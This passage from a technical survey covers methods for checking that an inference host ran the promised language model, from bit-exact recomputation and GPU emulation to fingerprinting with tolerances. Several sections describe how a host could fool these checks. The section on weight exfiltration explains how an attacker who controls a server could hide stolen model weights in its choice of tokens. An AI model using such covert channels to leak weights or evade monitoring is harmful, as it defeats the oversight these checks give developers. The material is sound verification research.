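All the engines above require the verifier to have the same type of GPU as the host. Cooper and colleagues try to remove that requirement with ReproFuse, which replaces the matrix multiplications in a model's linear layers, where most of the arithmetic happens.

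ReproFuse builds on LayerCast, a method from Yuan and colleagues that stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for the arithmetic. The extra precision makes differences between GPUs about 3,000 times smaller, so they rarely change a token, but it doesn't remove them. ReproFuse makes the GPUs perform the same operations. It avoids tensor cores, whose internal arithmetic varies between generations, and uses the GPU's ordinary multiply-and-add instructions, for which a standard prescribes the exact result. It chooses the configuration from the sizes of the matrices alone, never from a speed test on the local machine. When ReproFuse splits a sum, the number of parts depends only on the sum's length, and it adds the parts in a fixed order.

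In seven test multiplications, an A100, an L40S and an H100 produced identical bits. In full runs on 12 combinations of model and benchmark, greedy replies also matched, except on one problem, where one token differed. With LayerCast, replies differed on five of the 12 combinations, affecting up to 0.51% of problems.

These results are good enough for comparing text, but not for comparing value digests between any two of the GPUs. ReproFuse doesn't control attention, normalisation or sampling. The gap between the top two scores was bitwise identical at 98.4% of positions between the A100 and the L40S, but at only 9.6% when one of the pair was the H100. Hashes of the scores would therefore usually differ between an H100 and an older GPU.

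ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast because it reads the weights from memory in 16-bit form. It still does not use tensor cores. Compared with tensor cores using the lower-precision TF32 format, its multiplications took 2.4 times as long at typical decoding sizes and 5.6 times as long for prefill. A request's result stays the same only in batches of up to 64 rows, because larger batches use another configuration.

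### EigenAI: from a receipt to a penalty

In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe how deterministic inference could settle a dispute between a host and a client. They work at Eigen Labs, a cryptocurrency company. In their scheme, the host deposits money that it loses if it cheats.

The client's signed request names the model, a hash of the software container, the type of GPU, the driver version, the sampling rule and the seed. The operator runs the model, signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the output, and publishes the receipt with encrypted copies of the request and output. For a set period, anyone can challenge the result. If someone does, the system draws a committee of verifiers. Each verifier decrypts the request inside protected hardware, runs it again in the stated environment and checks whether every byte of the output matches. If at least two-thirds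 of the committee report a match, the result stands. Otherwise, the operator loses its deposit and the committee's majority output replaces the disputed one.

If G is the gain from cheating, S the deposit and p the chance of a challenge, the operator's expected gain from cheating is (1 − p)G − pS, which is negative when p is greater than G/(G + S). With a deposit 99 times the possible gain, challenging slightly more than 1% of results would be enough to make cheating unprofitable. This calculation assumes that every challenge catches the fraud. The scheme also depends on the protected hardware and on two-thirds of the verifiers' deposits belonging to honest parties. Even then, more than a third of a small committee could by chance be dishonest, and those members could make an honest operator lose its deposit.

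To test the engine, Alves and colleagues did 10,000 runs in total, using 1,000 prompts, on two machines with H100 GPUs. They hashed the prompt, scores and tokens of each run, and every hash matched. If each prompt counts as only one independent trial, the true mismatch rate under these conditions is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. No hashes matched between an A100 and an H100.

Those conditions were too easy to show that the special GPU kernels were necessary, because Cankaya's unmodified engines also gave identical bits when the GPU, software and batch size stayed the same. Varying the batch size is a more informative test, but Alves and colleagues changed it by only 20% either way. For a batch of 8, the size in their speed test, that means 7 to 9 requests, and ordinary engines also sometimes give the same bits at neighbouring batch sizes. On a busy server, the batch might go from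 one request to several hundred. Alves and colleagues also ran other work on the GPU at the same time without causing a mismatch, which is evidence against effects of thread timing but not against effects of batch size.

The company reports a 1.8% increase in latency for its engine, which is based on llama.cpp, at a batch size of 8 and a sequence length of 1,024. There is no comparison with vLLM or SGLang under heavy load, so the figure is weak evidence that a large host could adopt the scheme with as little slowdown. In the tests, faulty memory produced different bits until the team turned on error correction. In a live system, such a fault could have cost an honest operator its deposit.

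### Hidden requests and the agreed engine

An ordinary engine's value digests can contain evidence of undeclared requests, because the bits can depend on the batch size. A batch-invariant engine removes that dependence, so the verifier loses this evidence.

The verifier still depends on the host using the agreed engine. A host that switched to default vLLM to regain the lost throughput would fail the check even though it served the right model. From the mismatch, the verifier could tell that the host broke the agreement, but not whether it changed the engine, the driver or the weights. Attestation can narrow this down by identifying the engine the server loaded. If a host refuses to install the slower engine, the verifier has to reproduce the conditions under which the host's ordinary engine ran.

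A match shows only that two runs agree. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned zeros would satisfy their definition.

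## Recording the conditions and recomputing the exact result

A host can keep its ordinary engine instead of installing a slower one, and record the conditions under which each request ran. The verifier then repeats the request under the same conditions and expects the same bits. This relies on Cankaya's finding that unmodified engines repeat their results exactly under fixed conditions unless a GPU kernel uses atomic additions. The host has to avoid the few kernels that use these additions, but otherwise loses almost no speed.

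### What the host records

Cankaya lists five things that the verifier has to know:

| Condition | When it changes | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| GPU model | When the host replaces hardware | Addition inside the tensor cores, and approximations of functions such as the exponential |
| Exact weights, in the quantised form served | When the host deploys a new version | The numbers that the GPU multiplies |
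| Parallelism, separately for prefill and decoding | When the host reconfigures the server | How the GPUs divide each sum |
| Versions of CUDA, PyTorch and the attention and quantisation libraries, and any custom GPU kernels | With each update | The order of addition above the tensor cores |
| Batch size | At every forward pass | The shapes of the arrays, and so the library's choice of GPU kernel |

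Only the batch size changes while the server is running. At 50 passes a second, recording it in two bytes per pass would add less than 9 megabytes a day to the log. If the server mixes prefill and decoding in one pass, the host must also record each request's phase and length. With 200 requests per pass and four bytes for each, this would add about 3.5 gigabytes a day, which is still manageable.

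The list leaves out cache reuse. A server that reuses part of a prompt from an earlier request's cache may add the terms in a different order, so the host should also record which tokens came from the cache and how it computed their cached values.

The content of neighbouring requests had no effect in Cankaya's tests, so a verifier could fill the rest of the batch with arbitrary tokens instead of the other clients' text, except perhaps with mixture-of-experts models.

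The host could falsify any of these entries, but a false entry helps it only if the recomputed bits still match. A host that served a 4-bit model but recorded the 16-bit weights would fail the check.

### One hash for a long computation

The host also has to keep something to compare with the recomputed numbers. Cankaya suggests a hash of the last layer's output at the last token. In Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, that output has 2,560 numbers of 16 bits each, or 5,120 bytes.

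The last token is a good choice because attention connects it to the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. If the server used the wrong weights in layer 3 while processing the tenth token, the error would pass through the cache into the final tensor. Errors in the last layer's outputs at earlier tokens would not reach the final tensor this way, since the server uses those outputs only to choose the next token. The verifier computes them anyway, so it can check those token choices if it also knows the sampling settings and the seed.

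The host must send the hash before it learns which requests the verifier will check. Otherwise it could run the correct model on only those requests and use one that needs less compute for the rest.

### Imitating a GPU on a CPU

The simplest way to recompute a request is to run the same software on the same type of GPU. But a verifier may not have one, or may not trust its manufacturer. Cankaya therefore wrote an emulator that imitates the GPU's arithmetic, including every rounding step, on an ordinary CPU.

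According to *MMA-Sim* (2025), which models the matrix units of NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, no public document specifies exactly how these units do their arithmetic, so researchers have to infer it by feeding them carefully chosen numbers. Cankaya's emulator of the tensor cores builds on such measurements. On an A100, the emulator drops the bits that fall outside a 26-bit window, adds the rest as integers and cuts the result down to a 32-bit number.

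The GPU approximates some functions, such as the exponential and the reciprocal, with built-in tables. Cankaya ran the GPU's own instructions for these functions on every possible input and stored the answers. The table for the exponential covers all 2^32 inputs, about 4.3 billion. With these tables, the emulator can run without a GPU.

Besides emulating the tensor cores, the emulator has to add numbers in the same order as the GPU software. The order matters even within one long sum, because the size of the running total determines which digits of the next products fall outside the window. The emulator also rounds to BF16 wherever the GPU writes a result to memory. It has to reproduce the compiler's choices too, such as merging a multiplication and an addition in the attention code into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. The sines and cosines that encode a token's position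 also differ slightly between NVIDIA's mathematical library and the one that CPU programs normally use.

Cankaya first wrote the emulator for CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source library for matrix multiplication. PyTorch normally uses cuBLAS, whose choice of GPU kernel is hard to predict, so Cankaya queried cuBLAS for the kernel it would use for each matrix shape and saved the results in a catalogue. Building the catalogue for one model on one type of GPU takes minutes and produces a few megabytes of data. The emulator then assigns each kernel in the catalogue to one of four orders of addition.

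### The tests on Qwen3-4B

Each of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Cankaya compared the emulator's intermediate results with those of real GPUs. None of about 71 million values from the attention block differed for a 4,000-token text on an A100. The emulator's results for the feed-forward block also matched CUTLASS exactly on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. Cankaya then ran the whole model on the A100, from the first layer to the final scores, with texts of 32 and 250 tokens, and found no differences.

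The match with cuBLAS, which matters more for ordinary servers, was less complete. On the H100 with 100 tokens, 37.9% of the values from one multiplication in the feed-forward block differed. cuBLAS had used a GPU kernel from nvjet, a proprietary family whose order of addition Cankaya hadn't worked out. No values differed at 250 tokens or more. The results were the same with the H100's confidential mode on, which suggests that a verifier could combine recomputation with attestation.

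The published results for the L40 show a match only with CUTLASS. Against PyTorch with cuBLAS, 42.1% of the feed-forward block's outputs differed at 256 tokens and 16.7% at 8,000 tokens. Cankaya reports no catalogue tests on the L40, although every catalogue test on the closely related L40S matched cuBLAS.

The published emulator tests also appear to cover only whole texts processed in one pass, as in prefill. In decoding, each request contributes one row to the matrices, and the library may choose different GPU kernels. Most of a server's passes are decoding passes, so this gap is larger than the one left by the nvjet kernels. The tests compared the emulator with Hugging Face's Transformers library, not with a production engine such as vLLM.

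Cankaya also lists mixture-of-experts models and other manufacturers' chips as limitations. An inspection of the code for a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model found no arithmetic that the emulator lacked, but Cankaya hasn't emulated such a model. Other researchers have measured AMD's matrix units, so an emulator for AMD chips should be feasible.

### What exactness adds

A verifier could instead rerun the request on whatever GPU it has and check whether the numbers are close. Cankaya tested how much such a check would miss by repeating A100 runs on an H100 with one condition changed. Cankaya divided the resulting difference by the usual difference between the two GPUs when nothing else changes. A ratio near 1 means the check cannot distinguish the change from hardware noise.

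The wrong 4-bit quantisation method was easy to detect, with a ratio between 21 and 27. The ratio was at most 1.08 with the wrong batch size and 0.90 with the wrong degree of tensor parallelism. A verifier looking for evidence of undeclared requests in a batch therefore needs the exact bits.

The verifier also can't check a finished reply in one prefill pass. Even on an A100, the same GPU that produced the reply, this gave a ratio of 0.98 for the batch size used in decoding. To check the batch size, the verifier has to repeat or emulate each decoding pass.

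### Hawkeye

*Hawkeye*, by Badash, Boneh and colleagues at Pearl Research Labs and Stanford University (2026), also reproduces GPU arithmetic on a CPU, but only for matrix multiplication. Its main contribution is a series of tests to determine how a tensor core rounds.

One test puts 1, −1 and a very small number into the same sum, which in exact arithmetic leaves only the small number. On an A100, 2^-24 survived but 2^-25 disappeared, so the hardware discards everything beyond the 24th binary place. The H100 keeps one more place. Another test shows which terms the hardware adds together by checking whether large numbers within a group cancel before they can cause small numbers elsewhere to be lost. It confirmed that the A100 adds sixteen products in two steps of eight, whereas the H100 adds all sixteen and the running total at once.

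These differences can turn a nonzero result into zero. Suppose two of the first eight products are 1 and −1, the ninth is 2^-28 and the rest are zero. By this account, the A100 cancels the 1 and −1 and then adds the ninth product, which gives 2^-28. The H100 aligns all the terms with the 1, loses the 2^-28 and gives 0.

Badash and colleagues used such tests to build simulators for three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. The simulators matched the GPUs bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices. For blocks this small, an auditor needs to know only which GPU ran the computation. The researchers don't limit this claim to small blocks, but a model's matrices are much larger, and the library determines the order in which to add the blocks and whether to split the sums. Hawkeye's tests compared the simulators with the researchers' own GPU kernels, so they don't show which order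 cuBLAS would use.

| | Cankaya's emulator | Hawkeye |
|---|---|---|
| What it reproduces | Attention and feed-forward blocks, and one whole model | Matrix multiplication |
| Number formats tested | BF16 | FP16, BF16 and FP8 |
| Library choices | Catalogue for cuBLAS | Not covered |
| Published cost | An estimate of CPUs needed | 41 to 53 seconds for one 4,096 × 4,096 product on an Apple M4 Pro |

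Estimates of the computation needed differ widely. Cankaya considers an audit of 3,200 requests a day, each with 6,000 tokens, for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the audit needs 2 × 10^11 × 6,000 × 3,200, or about 3.8 × 10^18 operations. Three large server CPUs could do that in a day at normal speed. Cankaya multiplies the number of CPUs by at least ten to allow for the overhead of emulation, which gives about 30.

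Cankaya assumes that each CPU will emulate about 600 times as many operations a second as Hawkeye achieved on an M4 Pro. Hawkeye's simulator took 50 seconds to compute a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix product, which requires about 1.4 × 10^11 operations, so it does fewer than 3 billion a second. At that rate, one of Cankaya's 6,000-token requests would take about five days, and the daily audit would need some 16,000 M4 Pros. Badash and colleagues describe their code as an unoptimised baseline, and an M4 Pro is much smaller than the server CPU in Cankaya's estimate. Even so, the factor of ten is a guess that no published measurement supports.

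Recomputing on GPUs takes far less time. At the 527 trillion operations a second that Gond and colleagues measured for cuBLAS on an H100, one GPU would finish the arithmetic for the whole audit in about two hours. The audit would actually take longer, because decoding runs well below that speed. Even so, a commercial verifier that can rent the same type of GPU has little reason to emulate it.

Emulation requires less storage than an earlier way of auditing on different hardware. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, describes a scheme in which an auditor repeats a training run on another type of GPU. The company that trains the model stores its rounding decisions for the auditor to follow. Badash and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of storage. A verifier with an emulator can work out the rounding from a few recorded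 conditions.

### How many requests to check

A verifier can't repeat everything, so it picks requests at random. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k independent samples, the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1% of results are wrong, checking 459 random samples gives a 99% chance of finding at least one, because 0.99^459 is just under 0.01. If 0.1% are wrong, the verifier needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance. The total number of requests doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than the sample, so auditing a billion requests takes no more work than auditing a million.

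This is the same calculation as for the text-only audits described earlier, but in those audits a substituted reply was often indistinguishable from a genuine one. With exact recomputation, practically every false record in the sample fails. The host can't treat the sampled requests differently, because the verifier chooses them after the host has replied.

The formula requires independent samples, though, and Cankaya's cost estimate doesn't guarantee them. Cankaya counts each of the 3,200 requests, which come from 50 batches of 64, as a separate sample. That gives a 96% chance of detection if 0.1% of the records are false. But a server normally runs one model at a time, so a host that substitutes a model will probably do so for every request in a batch, and checking more than one request per batch then adds nothing. If false records fill whole batches, the chance of detection is only 1 −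 0.999^50, or about 5%. If 1% of the records are false, it is about 39%, however many requests each batch contains.

The verifier can fix this by drawing 459 requests separately from the whole log instead of a few complete batches. Each drawn request then has a 1% chance of being false, whether or not the false ones cluster. This takes more computation on a GPU, because the verifier has to rebuild the batch around each request. An emulator can compute a single request's row using only the recorded size of the batch, at least for models that aren't mixtures of experts.

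### A record made outside the server

Recomputation can show that a recorded input leads to a recorded output, but not that a client ever sent that input or received that output. A host that keeps both records could fabricate consistent entries for requests that never happened. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* addresses this by moving the record of traffic off the server. The paper is a working draft from MIRI on how rival states could check an agreement on AI.

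The proposed system would work as follows:

1. A network tap, a simple device that copies the data passing through a cable, sits on the only link in and out of a group of servers. It hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The operator receives the same hashes. It stores the traffic itself, together with a list that explains which hashes belong to which requests and the conditions needed for recomputation.
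3. Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes at random. The operator has to bring the matching data to an isolated room in its own data centre.
4. At least three small computer clusters in that room check the data against the hashes and recompute the requests. The operator trusts one cluster, the verifier another and a third party the last. They release a verdict only if all of them agree.

The clusters can use ordinary, untrusted GPUs. A small trusted device sends the GPU only the input, then compares the GPU's output with the operator's claimed result. A compromised GPU can't copy the claimed result because it never receives it, so it can pass only by doing the computation.

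Exact recomputation matters for two reasons. Clusters with different hardware have to produce the same verdict, or every audit would end in a dispute. And if the verifier accepted small differences, a host could hide a message in them, for instance by choosing between two almost equally likely tokens to send out stolen weights one bit at a time.

If the operator can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the audit outright. A recomputation that gives the wrong bits is harder to judge, because the operator may have run something else or recorded the wrong batch size, or a GPU may have miscalculated without triggering its error correction. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. The audit won't deter cheats who can pass off mismatches as faults, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as cheating. The draft says that the parties must agree on a procedure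 for investigating mismatches but doesn't supply one.

The system doesn't exist yet, and it needs guards and inspectors at the data centre, which a cloud company is unlikely to allow for an ordinary customer. But a model provider that runs its own API and only forwards requests to the rented servers already has a copy of the traffic that the host can't change. It would depend on the host only for the recorded conditions and the tensor hashes, and it could test both by recomputation.

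### Does every software update break it?

A published criticism of the draft is that exact recomputation demands too much of the software stack. The mathematical libraries, the communication between GPUs, the compiler's speed tests and every custom GPU kernel must all be repeatable. Much of this code is proprietary, and any new version can break repeatability without warning. An operator would have to freeze its software or revalidate each new version, and might move its serious work to unmonitored machines.

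The reply is that inference engines are normally repeatable already, and anyone can test this by running the same request twice. Cankaya's experiments support the claim of repeatability, since only certain integer-quantised models varied from run to run. The critic accepted the point for inference but not for training, where some standard GPU kernels use atomic additions.

However, the reply answers only half of the objection. A repeatable engine can still give different bits after an update, as Cankaya's own comparison of CUDA 11.8 and 12.1 showed. How much this matters depends on the method of recomputation. A verifier with the same type of GPU can install the host's new software and run a few requests twice to check that the results match. This takes little work if the host shares the software, including any custom GPU kernels.

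The objection is much stronger for an emulator. PyTorch's order of addition in normalisation has changed between versions, the emulator imitates one particular release of the attention code, and a new cuBLAS release may make the catalogue out of date. After each such change, someone may have to repeat part of the reverse engineering, and until they do, an honest host would fail verification. Emulation therefore seems better suited to a treaty, whose parties could agree on a short list of permitted versions, than to a cloud service that updates its engine whenever a faster one appears.

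### Work that never touches the hashed tensor

Undeclared requests in a batch don't always change the bits computed for the declared ones. During prefill, the effect disappeared above about 4,000 tokens, and the average prompt in the OpenRouter data that Cankaya cites has about 5,400 tokens. For decoding, an operator could look in advance for batch sizes that give identical bits and add undeclared requests only where they don't change the result.

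It could also run the undeclared requests in separate passes between the declared ones. The declared requests would then have exactly the batch sizes in the log, and every hash would match. Recomputation will not reveal such passes, or another model running on the same GPU.

Cankaya suggests looking for undeclared work by checking for the time and memory it uses. A verifier could use the recorded batch sizes to calculate how long the declared work should have taken, then compare that with the time the server was running. A gap would be suspicious under a treaty that required full use of the machines, but commercial servers are often idle, and an operator could say that demand was low.

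The verifier could fill the unused memory with random data and then request randomly chosen pieces under a deadline. A server that was also holding an undeclared model wouldn't have room for all the data and would have to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere, which takes longer. Filling the memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours. The delay would also be hard to detect, because reading from another server's memory adds only one or two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no experiment that has distinguished local reads from remote reads over a network.

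## Comparing results within a tolerance

A verifier that has neither the host's type of GPU nor a log of its batch sizes can still repeat a request and check whether its numbers are close to the host's. An ordinary hash doesn't work for this check, because any difference in the numbers produces an unrelated hash. Rounding the numbers before hashing them doesn't solve the problem, because two nearly equal numbers can round differently, as 0.449 and 0.451 do when rounded to one decimal place. Coarser rounding makes this rarer, but a hash covers many numbers, and one mismatch is enough to change it. If each of 128 numbers has an independent 1% chance of rounding differently, two honest runs produce the same hash only 0.99^128, or 28%, of the time.

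Researchers have tried two alternatives. In one, the host sends a fingerprint that changes only slightly when the underlying numbers change slightly. In the other, the verifier scores how far the host's result is from its own. Both need a threshold for how much difference to accept.

### TOPLOC: a fingerprint of the largest activations

Rounding affects small activations most. Each layer of a model adds its output to a running vector, and when two numbers of opposite sign nearly cancel, much of the small result may be rounding error. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) therefore use only the largest activations in the last layer's output. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by comparing exponents, the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale. Across 2,000 queries, the exponents of the 64 largest activations matched 99.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for all 4,096.

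For every 32 new tokens, the host records the 128 largest activations. It treats each one's position and value as a point, finds the polynomial of degree 127 through all 128 points, and stores the polynomial's 128 coefficients at two bytes each. With two more bytes for a number that the encoding needs, the fingerprint takes 258 bytes. Storing the 128 positions and values directly, at four bytes per position and two per value, would take 768 bytes, and storing all the activations for 32 tokens would take about 262,000 bytes.

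With only two activations, the polynomial is a straight line. If the largest values are 2 at position 1 and 8 at position 3, the line is y = 3x − 1, so the host stores 3 and −1. A verifier whose largest values are also at positions 1 and 3 puts those positions into the formula and recovers 2 and 8. If the verifier's largest values are at positions 1 and 4 instead, the formula gives 11 for position 4, a meaningless number that will probably fail the comparison. The real scheme uses whole-number remainders, so the encoding adds no rounding error.

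The verifier runs the prompt and the finished reply through the model in one prefill pass, which can be up to 100 times faster than generating the reply. It compares its 128 largest activations with the values recovered from the polynomial. Where the exponents agree, it measures the difference between the mantissas, which hold the significant digits. For BF16, it rejects the reply if the mean difference exceeds 10 units or the median exceeds 8. This tolerance is wide, because BF16 stores only 7 bits of mantissa and 10 units are therefore 4% to 8% of a number's size.

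The algorithm also has a limit for the exponents, but its meaning is unclear. As printed, the algorithm rejects a reply if more than 90 of the 128 exponents differ, although honest runs in BF16 never had more than 28 mismatches. The number 90 makes more sense as the minimum number of matches.

Ong and colleagues tested three models of 8 to 10 billion parameters on an A100, an RTX 4090 and a pair of RTX 4090s. Replies passed on every combination of generating and checking hardware, and the largest mean difference was 6.3 units. They also passed when generation and checking used different attention implementations. The method rejected every reply from a different model and every reply produced with a hidden instruction, such as one to advertise a vitamin supplement. It also rejected BF16 results when the verifier expected 32-bit arithmetic, but accepted 32-bit results when the verifier expected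 BF16.

A host trying to save money would probably make smaller changes than these. In preliminary tests, Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between BF16 and 8-bit inference, and they suspect that telling the two apart reliably may require the same device and attention software on both sides. They also describe two attacks that they leave to future work. A client could search for prompts that cause unusually large rounding errors, so that an honest host fails the check. A host could also write the reply with a small model, then run the finished text once through the large one to produce a valid fingerprint, because the fingerprint only shows that the large model processed the text.

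### DiFR: scores for tokens and activations

*DiFR* includes a score, called Token-DiFR, that does check which model chose the tokens. It applies to servers that sample by adding random noise to each token's score, as vLLM does. If ℓ_i is the model's score for token i, T the temperature and g_i the noise generated from the seed, the server picks the token with the highest total

z_i = ℓ_i + T·g_i

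The verifier uses the same seed, so it can generate the same noise. It runs the prompt and reply through its own copy of the model and finds the token t̂ with the highest total at each position. If the host reported t*, the score for that position is

δ = z_t̂ − z_t*

The score is zero when the tokens match. Suppose the verifier's totals for three tokens are 5.1, 5.0 and 2.3. If the host reported the second token, δ is 0.1, which numerical noise could explain. If it reported the third, δ is 2.8, which is much harder to explain by noise. The verifier caps each score at a fixed maximum, averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from trusted runs.

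The host needs to send only the tokens, but it must accept the client's seed and use sampling code the verifier knows. The researchers haven't tested the method with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens for the large one to check.

Activation-DiFR compares numbers from inside the model. For a token with D activations in a vector a, the host sends a much shorter vector f = Pa, where P is a random matrix with k rows and D columns that both sides generate from a shared seed. The verifier computes f̂ = Pâ from its own activations and measures the distance

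d = ‖f − f̂‖₂

A random projection like this approximately preserves the relative distances between vectors, so a large difference in the activations usually shows up in the fingerprint. Every token provides some evidence, even if both sides chose the same token. In the hardest test, with an A100 serving the model and an H200 checking it, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token to match the accuracy TOPLOC reached with 32 bytes.

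Like TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR doesn't check the sampling. The DiFR paper argues that a host using a quantised model would also have to run the correct one to produce valid fingerprints, which would cost as much as the quantised model saves. But the host could still save money by running the correct model in one prefill pass over the finished reply, since prefill, by the paper's own estimate, often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as decoding.

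### What the DiFR tests detected

The researchers tested both scores on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million output tokens per configuration. Their reference was vLLM on an H200 in BF16. Honest variations included running on A100 GPUs, splitting a model across four GPUs, and using Hugging Face's software. The faults included 4-bit weights, an 8-bit key-value cache, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and the wrong seed.

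Even with 4-bit weights, 92% to 93% of tokens matched the verifier's, compared with 95% to almost 100% in honest runs. Token-DiFR therefore needs many tokens to distinguish 4-bit runs from honest ones.

The main claim of *DiFR* is that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC covers every possible threshold, including some with far too many false alarms. *DiFR* also reports an AUC restricted to false-alarm rates below 1%, which is 0.977 for the same test. If A is the restricted AUC, the average detection rate in that range is about 2A − 1, or 95% here. The table gives this rate for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models.

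| Score | Tokens | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | 100 | 58% | 7% |
| Token-DiFR | 300 | 95% | 17% |
| Token-DiFR | 1,000 | 100% | 44% |
| Token-DiFR | 3,000 | 100% | 86% |
| Token-DiFR | 10,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Activation-DiFR | 2 | 97% | 14% |
| Activation-DiFR | 8 | 100% | 86% |
| Activation-DiFR | 16 | 100% | Almost 100% |

By the same calculation, Token-DiFR almost never detected the temperature change, even with 10,000 tokens. It did detect the change within a few thousand tokens when the verifier had the same GPU type, parallelism and engine as the host.

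Detection also depends on how the verifier combines the scores. The researchers simulated a bug that made the server choose at random between the two most probable tokens 1% of the time. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging the scores hid the bug, but a statistic that counted only the most extreme scores detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

One honest configuration scored worse than a faulty one. Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 0.06 with Hugging Face's software, while the 4-bit model averaged 0.05 on vLLM. (These averages exclude tokens that the verifier's sampling filters would have removed, which were more common with the 4-bit model.) The researchers removed the Hugging Face runs from their main set of honest results because the differences seemed too large to accept as noise. They say users must decide which differences are acceptable, so choosing a threshold partly defines the service.

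In November 2025 the researchers also checked five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero, where the verifier needs no seed. Groq's results were close to BF16, and SiliconFlow's were close to the 8-bit format it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template, which probably explains much of their difference, so the difference was not evidence that either had quantised the model. A dishonest host could pass such a check by using the correct model only for requests at temperature zero.

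### False alarms and missed substitutions

A simpler check is to count the tokens in a reply that differ from the verifier's own, and reject the reply if the count exceeds a threshold. In the *DiFR* tests of Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 2% of tokens differed when an honest host split the model across four GPUs, and about 7% differed with 4-bit weights. A 300-token reply would therefore have about 6 mismatches on average from the honest host and about 21 from a host that substituted 4-bit weights. Both counts vary from reply to reply, so lowering the threshold rejects more honest replies, while raising it accepts more substituted ones.

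If mismatches occur independently, the binomial distribution gives the error rates. The last two columns are for a case in which the verifier audits 10,000 replies, 100 of them from the 4-bit model.

| Flag a reply with more than | Honest replies flagged | Substitutes missed | False alarms | Substitutes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mismatches | 4.1% | 0.5% | 406 | 99 or 100 |
| 12 mismatches | 0.8% | 2.1% | 81 | 98 |
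| 15 mismatches | 0.04% | 10% | 4 | 90 |

With the limit at 10, about four in five flagged replies are genuine. Raising the limit to 15 removes nearly all the false alarms but lets one in ten substitutes through.

These rates depend on the honest provider's hardware and software. On a single A100, about 3% of tokens differed, and a limit of 12 mismatches would flag about 12% of honest replies. With Hugging Face's software, 5% differed, and the same limit would flag about three-quarters of honest replies. Mismatches tend to cluster where several next tokens are plausible, so real error rates would probably be higher than the binomial figures.

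The verifier could instead pool the tokens from all the replies, but this works poorly against a host that cheats rarely. If the host substitutes 1% of replies, the overall mismatch rate rises only from 2% to 2.05%. Detecting this difference with both error rates at 1% would take about 1.7 million tokens. If the verifier checks replies one at a time with the limit at 15, it needs about 510 replies, or 153,000 tokens, for a 99% chance of flagging at least one substitute. Those checks also have about a 20% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so a single flagged reply isn't enough to accuse the host.

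### How much information an accepted reply can hide

A wider tolerance lets an attacker who controls the server hide more stolen weight data in its replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) uses scores like Token-DiFR to limit how quickly an attacker can extract the weights undetected.

In one system, every reply leaves through a gateway that the attacker doesn't control. The gateway records the prompt, the seed and the reply, and a separate trusted server checks a secret random sample of these records. For each token, the trusted server estimates the probability that an honest server with the same seed would have produced that token, given ordinary numerical noise. It flags tokens or replies whose probability is too low.

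Counting the replies that can pass the check gives the limit on hidden information. Suppose the checker accepts a reply of ℓ tokens only if its estimated probability is at least 2^(−ℓτ), where τ is the threshold. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, so at most 2^(ℓτ) replies can pass. By choosing one of them, the attacker can send at most ℓτ bits. If τ is 0.05, a 1,000-token reply can hide at most 50 bits. An attacker free to choose any token from a vocabulary of 128,000 could send about 17 bits per token, or 17,000 bits in the same reply.

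Rinberg and colleagues tested models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that an undetected attacker could send less than 0.5% of the information otherwise possible. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a system with roughly a terabyte of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because the abstract gives it as below 10^-2, or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10^-2 percent, or 0.01%. A million checks would produce 10,000 false alarms at 1% and 100 at 0.01%.

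The limit applies only to attackers who want to avoid detection, since someone willing to be caught could send data faster until the provider intervened. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that data can't leave any other way, such as through the timing of replies. That assumption suits a provider that routes all traffic from its own data centre through a guarded gateway. The limit offers little protection against a cloud company that can read the weights, because the company has its own network connections and doesn't need to hide the data in replies.

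### Deriving a tolerance for each operation

Thresholds set from honest runs may be wrong for hardware or inputs that the verifier hasn't tested. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, calculate how much rounding could change each operation in a model, such as a matrix multiplication. They start from the standard rule that rounding changes the result of one addition or multiplication by a relative error of at most u, which is 2^-24 in 32-bit arithmetic. If s is the exact sum of n numbers x_i and ŝ is the computed sum, then

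|ŝ − s| ≤ γ_(n−1) · Σ|x_i|, where γ_k = ku/(1 − ku)

This limit holds for any reduction order, so the verifier doesn't need to know which one the GPU used. For 4,096 numbers, γ is about 0.00024. If their absolute values add up to 100, any correctly computed sum lies within 0.024 of the exact one.

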